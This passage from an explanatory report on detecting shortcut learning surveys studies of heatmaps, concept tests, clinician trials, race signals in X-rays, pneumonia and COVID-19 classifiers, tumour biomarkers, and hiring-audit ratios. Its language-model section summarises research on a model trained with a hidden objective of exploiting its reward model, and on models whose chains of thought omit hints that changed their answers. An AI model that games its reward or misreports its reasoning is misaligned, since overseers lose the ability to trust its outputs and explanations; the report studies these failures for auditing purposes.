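To judge the heatmaps, the researchers used a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

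- **Known cue:** the spurious model's heatmap for an image with the cue, against an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the spurious model's heatmap against a normal model's, for an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because an engineer who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** the normal model's heatmap against the spurious model's, for an image with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal model would look as if it used the cue.

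The table shows the results for the hand X-rays. One method, guided backpropagation, behaved differently from the other three.

| Comparison | Tag, three methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.49 | 0.51 |

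The heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well in images that contained it. They failed to highlight the blur even when it was visible. Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag best, but it produced similar heatmaps for the spurious and normal models, whether or not the image had a tag.

Because of these false alarms, an engineer who sees a bright tag in a heatmap can't conclude from that alone that the model relies on the tag. In the dog photographs, the normal models' heatmaps for images with a tag had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the ideal heatmap of a model that used only the tag. The engineer would have to remove the tag and see whether the model's answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses.

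The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag, but by their own rule of thumb, 0.35 to 0.39 is only weak similarity. For three of the four methods, the two models' heatmaps did differ. But two sound models trained from different random seeds would also produce somewhat different heatmaps, so the difference doesn't necessarily point to a fault. The engineer in their example also has no normal model to compare with the one being checked.

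The concept method had fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not statistically distinguish the spurious models from the normal ones. A version that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

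Ranking the training images helped only if the user started with an image that contained the cue and then noticed it in the top-ranked images. Worse, one common check made the spurious models look better. It measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image, and that share rose when the model relied on the cue.

### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether dog-breed classifiers were ready to recommend, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and the others also saw an explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

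| What participants saw | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with concept scores clearly rejected the spurious model. But the explanations gave uninformed participants a little more warning than the paper's title suggests. Those who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, whereas those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. Still, a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a model, and a lower rating doesn't mean that someone has identified the cue.

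The students who used LIME on the husky classifier did much better, but snow was an easier cue to guess. A quarter of the people in the later study were also unfamiliar with machine learning, so specialists might have done better.

### Heatmaps that only a machine can read

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that the measures in the blind test were hard to interpret. They built perfect heatmaps for a toy task and compared them with random noise. On the known-cue measure, the perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965.

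They proposed training a second classifier, a detector, to tell from an explanation whether it came from a spurious model. If the explanations carry no information about the fault, the detector can only guess and will be right half the time. For an ideal detector, the average penalty $\ell$ would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{spurious}},\, P_{\text{normal}})$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real detectors fell short of the ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead. On the toy task, it was 82% for the perfect heatmaps and 51% for the noise.

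For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and visual noise), the researchers trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones to recognise simple shapes. They trained the detector on the explanations of 70 models of each type and tested it on the other 30 of each.

| Type of explanation | Detector's accuracy, flat shapes | Detector's accuracy, 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
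| Influential training images | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Concepts | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

Most surprisingly, the detector still identified the spurious models from heatmaps of images that did not contain the cue or belong to the affected class. With 3D shapes, it did so at least 98% of the time, although the heatmaps contained nothing that a person would obviously notice. With flat shapes, the rate was only 59% to 69%.

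The detector had learned from 70 models with the same cue, and an engineer who can train 70 such models already knows what to look for. The cue was therefore unknown only in a narrow sense, although the paper's subtitle says that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. A stronger test would train the detector on models that rely on a stripe and try it on models that rely on a square. The two studies are compatible because explanations can contain traces of a shortcut that people can't see. But nobody has shown that a machine can recognise the traces of a cue it has never encountered.

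### Have newer methods passed a blind test?

Researchers have tested few of the newer methods on cues they did not already suspect. Delzer and Bender's tests of heatmap clustering involved cues that researchers already knew, and so did the search based on concept circuits.

The closest equivalent for language models is an experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Three teams found the hidden objective, using sparse features, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only submit prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

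This is encouraging, and it supports the case for giving auditors more than black-box access. But the teams had two advantages that an engineer with an ordinary model lacks. They knew there was something to find, and the training data included documents that described the flaws.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want developers to judge models by their internal workings as well as their scores, but they conclude that detecting spurious correlations "remains a significant challenge for current interpretability methods". Sparse autoencoders have shown promise when the cue is simple, and they can help find mislabelled examples, but they often fail on data unlike their training data. This part of the assessment relies on studies from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't cover the newest tools.

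One of their examples suggests that better tools alone won't solve the problem. A model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form, but in the available text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would mean the model is using a stereotype, or "male", which would be harmless. That text can't show which, so the researcher needs a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another job, just as someone testing the model without looking inside it would.

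### A signal that nobody can point to

Researchers sometimes know that an image contains information about a patient but can't say where. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and many assume race plays no part in reading one.

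On chest X-rays, the networks had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99. They still reached 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from other collections, so the practices of a single hospital can't easily explain the result. The AUC was 0.81 for mammograms and 0.87 to 0.90 for chest CT scans from other collections.

The researchers then looked for the source of the signal by trying to predict race from possible explanations alone and by altering the X-rays in many ways.

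| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases only | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas clipped, to remove bone density | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| X-rays reduced to 160 by 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
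| X-rays with the regions highlighted by heatmaps covered | at least 0.67 |

No single region of the X-ray was essential. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough for almost the same accuracy as the whole. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only the fine detail, the networks still performed well on images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. Even at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels, the predictions were slightly better than chance.

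Blur and noise weakened the signal considerably, but a blur strong enough to hide a patient's race would probably also hide many signs of disease. That makes it hard to remove the part of the image that reveals race so that a diagnostic model cannot use it, and heatmaps did not help find that part.

The result may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tried to predict race from ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models were less accurate and transferred poorly between institutions, and they seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups. In the X-ray study, Gichoya and colleagues also got a result that fits their main conclusion less well, an AUC of only 0.75 when they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases. Disease may therefore contribute more than the recorded diagnoses suggest,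 although the change in training data could also have affected the result.

The researchers trained the networks in this study to predict race. A network trained to detect pneumonia might ignore the information those networks used. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish any new differences in accuracy between racial groups, yet they write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. Their experiments don't show this, and showing it would require testing the diagnostic model itself.

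That person wouldn't need to know what the signal looks like. A hospital that records patients' race can compare a model's errors across racial groups, and Gichoya and colleagues recommend doing so. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the model had used race.

### Clinicians with a faulty assistant

A doctor has only a few minutes to assess advice from a model that an engineer could examine for weeks. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help doctors notice a systematic fault in a model. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

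Two cases came without advice from a model, to establish a baseline. Six came with a model's predictions, some from a standard model and some from deliberately biased ones. One biased model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw explanations of the predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heatmaps on the patients' X-rays.

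The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. The table shows how it changed, in figures that HealthDay (2023) also reported.

| Model's advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Bad advice harmed the clinicians' judgement far more than good advice helped it. Explanations reduced the harm by only about 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but explanations clearly didn't restore the clinicians' judgement. Only about a third of the clinicians had known beforehand that a model could be biased in this way.

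The participants judged written cases and could not examine patients, which might have made them rely more on the model. Still, smaller studies have also found that heatmaps add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

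### Asking a language model

A language model can describe its reasons in words, which might reveal a cue that nobody had thought of. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested such explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a cue added to the prompt. In one version, the prompt included solved examples in which the right answer was always (A), and in another, the user suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 that the researchers checked mentioned the cue.

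Later models write much longer chains of thought, but they still leave out things that influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

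A rate of 25% sounds poor, but it could be enough to expose a shortcut that affects many decisions. If each mention were an independent event, the chance of at least one mention in ten affected answers would be

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$$

However, mentions probably aren't independent, and their rate depends on the cue. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the hiring models' justifications, so a model may be least likely to mention the cues that matter most in hiring. An unexpected cue in a model's explanation is therefore worth following up, but the absence of one is no evidence that the model is free of shortcuts.

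#### Training models to explain themselves

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried to make these accounts more accurate through training. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. In one task, they put a hint such as "Hint: A" into a multiple-choice question, removed it, and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They then trained the model to answer "If the cue were removed, how would your answer change?" The other tasks concerned moral judgements of people's stories and refusals of users' requests.

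Training can change how a model behaves, so an explanation that was correct at the start may be out of date by the end. To limit this, Guo and colleagues minimised a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{error in the explanations} + \lambda \times \text{change in the model's ordinary answers}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training discourages changes in behaviour. Some changes happened anyway. When the trained model behaved differently from the original, its explanations could match only one of the two. They matched its own behaviour in 79% of such cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, although all the training examples described the original model. With $\lambda$ set to zero, the explanations fitted the original model better.

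The researchers also copied activations from one question to another. Copies that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained with $\lambda = 0$. This suggests that the answer and the explanation partly depend on the same internal calculations, and so that the model had learned more than how to sound plausible.

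But the question tells the model which cue to consider. A developer who suspects the hint can delete it and run the model again, which is more reliable than asking. Someone who doesn't suspect a particular cue could ask about each sentence of a loan application, or delete the sentences one at a time. Neither approach would reveal a preference for formal English, because style isn't confined to one sentence. The training would be more useful for finding unknown cues if it also worked for open questions, such as what in the application affected the decision.

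### What each method needs in advance

Both inspection and output tests require some prior knowledge, but not the same knowledge.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What a successful result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | An input that contains the cue | The cue's position, if it has one |
| Concept test | Examples of the cue | Whether a class responds to it |
| Ranking of training images | An input that contains the cue | Training images that share it |
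| Clustering of heatmaps | Many inputs, some with the cue, and a person to interpret the clusters | A group of inputs that the model handles differently |
| Sparse features | Inputs that activate the feature, and a person who can see that it's irrelevant | A possible cue |
| Counterfactual pairs | The attribute to change | The size of its effect |
| Automated pipeline | A language model that suggests the attribute | The size of its effect |
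| Accuracy by subgroup | A record of who belongs to which group | A difference in errors, but not its cause |
| External validation | Data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer | A drop in accuracy, but not its cause |

The last two methods can reveal a fault even when nobody suspects a particular cue. They are the most useful place to start in that case, although they can't identify the cue.

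Inspection becomes more useful after such a warning. Suppose the model that relies on hospital marks is used at a third hospital, where the X-rays have no marks, and its accuracy falls to 50%. An engineer would then know something is wrong and would have two sets of X-rays to compare. Heatmaps of the older images could point her to the marks, and she could confirm this by painting them out. If the cue were a slight blur, the heatmaps would probably not reveal it, and she would have to think of blurring the images herself.

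Readable models have an advantage here, at least for data in tables. The doctors who examined the pneumonia model's curves didn't need to suspect chest pain, because it had its own curve and they could look at every curve.

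## How common are these failures in medical systems?

The best-documented medical shortcuts come from models that researchers trained for their own studies. These models can show how a shortcut arises, but not how often shortcuts occur in products that regulators have authorised for sale. The companies that make those products may have used more varied data or tested for the problem. Testing a product before sale also differs from measuring its performance in use, because patients, scanners and doctors' habits vary between hospitals.

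### Pneumonia at three institutions

The pneumonia classifier that could identify hospitals from a metal token on the scan is an early example. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The hospital's pneumonia labels also included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as possible pneumonia.

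These differences alone make a high score easy to get. About 91.5% of the pneumonia cases at Mount Sinai and the NIH came from Mount Sinai, and about 79.9% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore has an AUC of about

$$0.915 \times 0.799 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.915 \times 0.201 + 0.085 \times 0.799) \approx 0.86$$

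The second term gives half credit for pairs from the same hospital, which the rule can't rank. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images. Their networks, which did see the images, had these AUCs:

| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

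The network did no worse in Indiana than at Mount Sinai or the NIH taken separately, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in the last row does not show that it failed there. The 0.931 is misleading because the network achieved it partly by assigning a higher risk of pneumonia to Mount Sinai patients, who were more likely to have it. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

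To test whether the networks used the hospital as a cue for pneumonia, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on pooled test images | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
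| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored on the pooled images, but they did not improve on the images from Indiana. The uneven data may have made them worse there, though the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

Removing the metal token would not have solved the problem. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. Training at a single hospital doesn't fully solve the problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used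 scanners from different manufacturers and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

### COVID-19 and borrowed X-rays

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained classifiers on X-rays of infected patients from one source and of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks on 408 positive X-rays from an online collection, compiled from scientific publications and websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first set. Although the Spanish images all came from one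 region, the positive and negative ones still belonged to separate archives.

DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, and the gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Heatmaps highlighted the edges of the images and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. They then swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. Adding a marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and adding one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping the markers changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size, which is direct evidence that the networks relied on the markers.

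External validation could still overstate how much these networks had learned about the disease. For example, they could detect a patient's sex in both sets of images, so if men tested positive more often than women in both places, a network could use sex as a cue and stay accurate at the new hospital. Zech and colleagues give a similar example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube. It would do well at any hospital where most of the patients in the test had already been treated, but could then miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

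DeGrave and colleagues tested their own recreations of the published classifiers, and they describe the training data as close to the worst case. Better data can avoid at least some of the spurious cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search of four COVID-19 X-ray collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. The search found both differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, and neither in the three collections that medical professionals had curated. However, it covered only these two possible cues.

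According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review one year into the COVID-19 pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and shortcuts were a major reason. Since few of these models were ready for patients, their failures are poor evidence of how often models that rely on shortcuts are used in patient care.

### Biomarkers that occur together

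The cues in the X-ray studies had nothing to do with disease. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler problem in models that examine microscope images of tumours. These models predict biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene, that doctors use to choose a treatment. Laboratory tests can detect the biomarkers directly, but predicting them from an image would be faster and cheaper. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

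Biomarkers often occur together. In colorectal cancer, mutations in the BRAF gene are common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair. The researchers measured such links with odds ratios. Here is an invented example with 200 tumours:

| | MSI | No MSI |
|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutation | 30 | 20 |
| No BRAF mutation | 10 | 140 |

The odds of a BRAF mutation are 30 to 10 with MSI and 20 to 140 without it, so the odds ratio is

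$$\text{OR} = \frac{30/10}{20/140} = 21$$

A value of 1 would mean no link, and a value below 1 would mean that the biomarkers occur together less often than chance would predict. The researchers checked each link with Fisher's exact test, as they explain in their replies to reviewers in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. The test keeps the row and column totals fixed and calculates how often chance alone would produce a table at least as uneven as the one observed. Because they tested many pairs, they also limited the expected share of false positives among the links they reported.

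In the invented example, a model that detects only MSI would have an AUC of 0.77 for BRAF mutations. It would correctly identify 60% of the tumours with a mutation and 93% of those without one. But among tumours with MSI, it would give every patient the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5. Dawood and colleagues looked for this pattern by measuring accuracy separately in groups of patients with the same status for a linked biomarker or the same tumour grade, which is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks.

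Accuracy was often lower within these groups. For mutations in the TP53 gene in breast cancer, the AUC was 0.84 over all patients but about 0.73 for models trained and tested within a single grade. The smaller training sets may explain part of that drop. An AUC of 0.73 also means the models had learned something beyond grade.

After one reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the types of model in the study, the researchers added tests with TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides. The table shows AUCs for predicting TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer, using models trained on patients from one collection (TCGA) and tested on patients from another (CPTAC).

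| Model built on TITAN | TCGA, all grades | TCGA, high grade | CPTAC, all grades | CPTAC, high grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Another TP53 model's AUC on high-grade tumours fell from 0.70 in TCGA to 0.36 in CPTAC, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute the drop to TP53 mutations being more strongly linked to high grade in TCGA than in CPTAC. That can't fully explain it, because every tumour in this comparison was high-grade.

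Whether grade is a spurious cue depends on the task, as with the backgrounds in the bird photographs. A model that only had to estimate how dangerous a tumour was could reasonably use grade, because it contains real information about the cancer. But a doctor choosing a drug needs to know the particular mutation. MSI suggests that immunotherapy may work, whereas a BRAF mutation calls for different drugs, so a model that confuses them could lead to the wrong treatment.

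The models also added little to what pathologists already knew. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the models were just over 80% accurate for certain tasks, compared with about 75% for predictions from grade alone. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models could help decide which patients to test first but should not replace the laboratory test.

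### Good averages at a new hospital

Some researchers had reason to think that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice. When they compared many models, the ones that did best on data like their training data usually also did best on data from elsewhere. If models often scored well by using cues that fail in new places, the two rankings should differ.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues showed that averages can hide such changes. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B at the hospital that supplied the training data. At a new hospital with 1,000 patients, A is correct for 80% of one group of 750 and 90% of the other 250, while B is correct for 82% and 70%. A is more accurate overall, with 825 correct answers against 790, but B is more accurate in the group that makes up three-quarters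 of the patients.

The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several tasks and recorded which images or texts from the new setting each model got right. An algorithm called OODSelect then looked for a subset $s$ of a chosen size $S$ on which the models' ranking was reversed as far as possible:

$$\min_{s}\; \text{corr}\big(\text{accuracy on familiar data},\ \text{accuracy on } s\big) \quad \text{subject to } |s| = S$$

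The correlation is calculated across models, so a negative value means that models that do better on familiar data tend to do worse on the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues counted a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal, and checked it on models they had not used in the search. The table shows the largest subsets they found in four of the tasks.

| Task | Examples in the new setting | Largest subset with a reversal | Share |
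|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with or without a finding | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 chest X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 55,000, a share the paper rounds down to 75%. Random subsets did not produce a reversal, and subsets of the images that models most often got wrong generally didn't either, so difficult cases alone don't explain the result.

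In MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That range is the share of new data on which the model ranks last, not its error rate. A model can rank last on a group of patients and still be right about most of them, as model A was in the example. A negative correlation over thousands of models also doesn't mean that the top one always comes last. The 6% comes from sketches of objects, so it isn't evidence about medical systems.

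The study weakens the argument that shortcuts must be rare because models that perform well usually continue to do so, but it gives less support to the claim that shortcuts are common. A spurious cue would produce a reversal, but the study did not identify such a cue in the X-rays or confirm one by editing the images. It did find that models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area.

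### Fairness at a new hospital

Networks can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, but a network that diagnoses disease might not use that information. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for signs that such networks do use it. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using several training methods and four diagnostic tasks. To measure how much a network had learned about age, sex or race, they froze its internal features and trained a new final layer to predict each attribute from them.

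They then compared errors between groups. When the task was to recognise a healthy X-ray, they measured how often a network labelled ill patients healthy, since that mistake could delay treatment. For the other tasks, they measured how often it missed the disease. Error rates for the youngest and oldest adults differed by up to 30 percentage points. Networks that had learned more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps between groups, with correlations of 0.82 for age when recognising healthy X-rays and 0.71 for race when detecting fluid around the lungs.

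Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts. The correlations alone don't prove this, because the training method could have affected both quantities. But methods designed to remove demographic information or to protect the worst-off group removed much of the gap with little loss of AUC, which makes the conclusion more plausible. However, networks with more equal error rates in recognising healthy X-rays had larger differences in calibration between groups, so the same predicted risk could correspond to different actual risks in different groups.

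Changes that made models fairer in Boston did not reliably make them fairer elsewhere. The researchers examined 16 combinations of task and attribute on X-rays from other places. In five, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the new data, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. Overall accuracy transferred much better. A hospital that buys a model with good fairness results from elsewhere would therefore still need to measure errors among its own patients. If it had to choose a model before it had such data, one that had learned little about patients' demographics would often be the safer choice.

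### From research models to products

Researchers trained the models in all these studies themselves, so the results do not show how often products that hospitals buy fail. Health systems were already using the care-management algorithm when researchers measured its bias, but the researchers traced that bias to the use of medical spending as the training label, not to a spurious cue.

If a sepsis alarm misses many cases at a new hospital, it may have learned habits specific to the hospitals where its developers trained it. But it may also miss cases because the new hospital has different patients or defines sepsis differently. Similarly, a product recall would be evidence of a shortcut only if somebody traced the fault to a spurious cue.

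Most systems may never be tested for shortcuts. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 173 papers on detecting and correcting shortcuts in medical imaging, analysed 37 of them in detail, and concluded that most machine-learning studies in the field neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, adds that validation at several outside hospitals is still uncommon and that studies often omit subgroup results.

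These are findings about missing tests, and people can easily mistake them for findings about failures. Suppose there are 100 systems, researchers have tested 20, and 12 of those rely on a shortcut. With $F$ known failures, $U$ untested systems and $N$ systems in total, the true failure rate lies in the range

$$\frac{F}{N} \;\le\; \text{failure rate} \;\le\; \frac{F+U}{N}$$

which here runs from 12% to 92%. The 60% rate among tested systems would be a fair estimate for all 100 only if the researchers had picked the 20 at random.

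Studies of these failures rarely examine a representative sample of medical systems. Zech and colleagues pooled hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia, and DeGrave and colleagues deliberately copied a flawed way of collecting data. Yang and colleagues chose diagnostic tasks in which earlier studies had already found unequal errors. Salaudeen and colleagues used an algorithm designed to find reversals. These are sensible ways to study how models fail, but they would inflate any failure rate calculated from the results. Other failures go uncounted because the misleading cue also predicts the diagnosis at the test hospital, as a chest tube might, or because nobody thought to look for it. These studies can't establish whether the overcounting or the undercounting is larger.

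A useful estimate would require a random sample of products in use, tests at hospitals that had no part in their development, and edited images to confirm any suspected cue. The sample would also have to be fairly large. If 30 randomly chosen products all passed a perfect test, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

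## How common are these failures in hiring, welfare and policing?

Medicine mostly lacks published tests of commercial software that organisations already use, but New York City requires them for software used in hiring and promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced this requirement, Local Law 144, since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use software to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

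### The impact ratio

The audits report an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. This is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Anzenberg and colleagues used the same measure to compare language models. If the software advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, which is below the regulators' usual threshold of 0.80. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the software.

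A ratio of 0.75 can have many causes. The job might require a licence that 40% of the male applicants and 30% of the female applicants hold. Or the software might mark down CVs that contain the word "women's", as Amazon's tool reportedly did. An auditor would need something like counterfactual pairs to separate these explanations, but the law requires only rates and ratios. A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out a shortcut, because software that chose people by the font of their CVs might treat men and women equally.

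When software gives scores instead of making selections, the audit counts the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the score an employer requires. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5%/15%, or 0.33.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Suppose two employers each use the same software on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. One advances 400 men and 200 women, and the other advances 200 men and 400 women. The pooled rate is 30% for both sexes, so both employers could publish a ratio of 1, although each has a ratio of 0.5.

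### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. DCWP kept no public list, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share of the 116 audits |
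|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No date of first use that the researchers could identify | 86% |
| No job that the researchers could identify | 62% |

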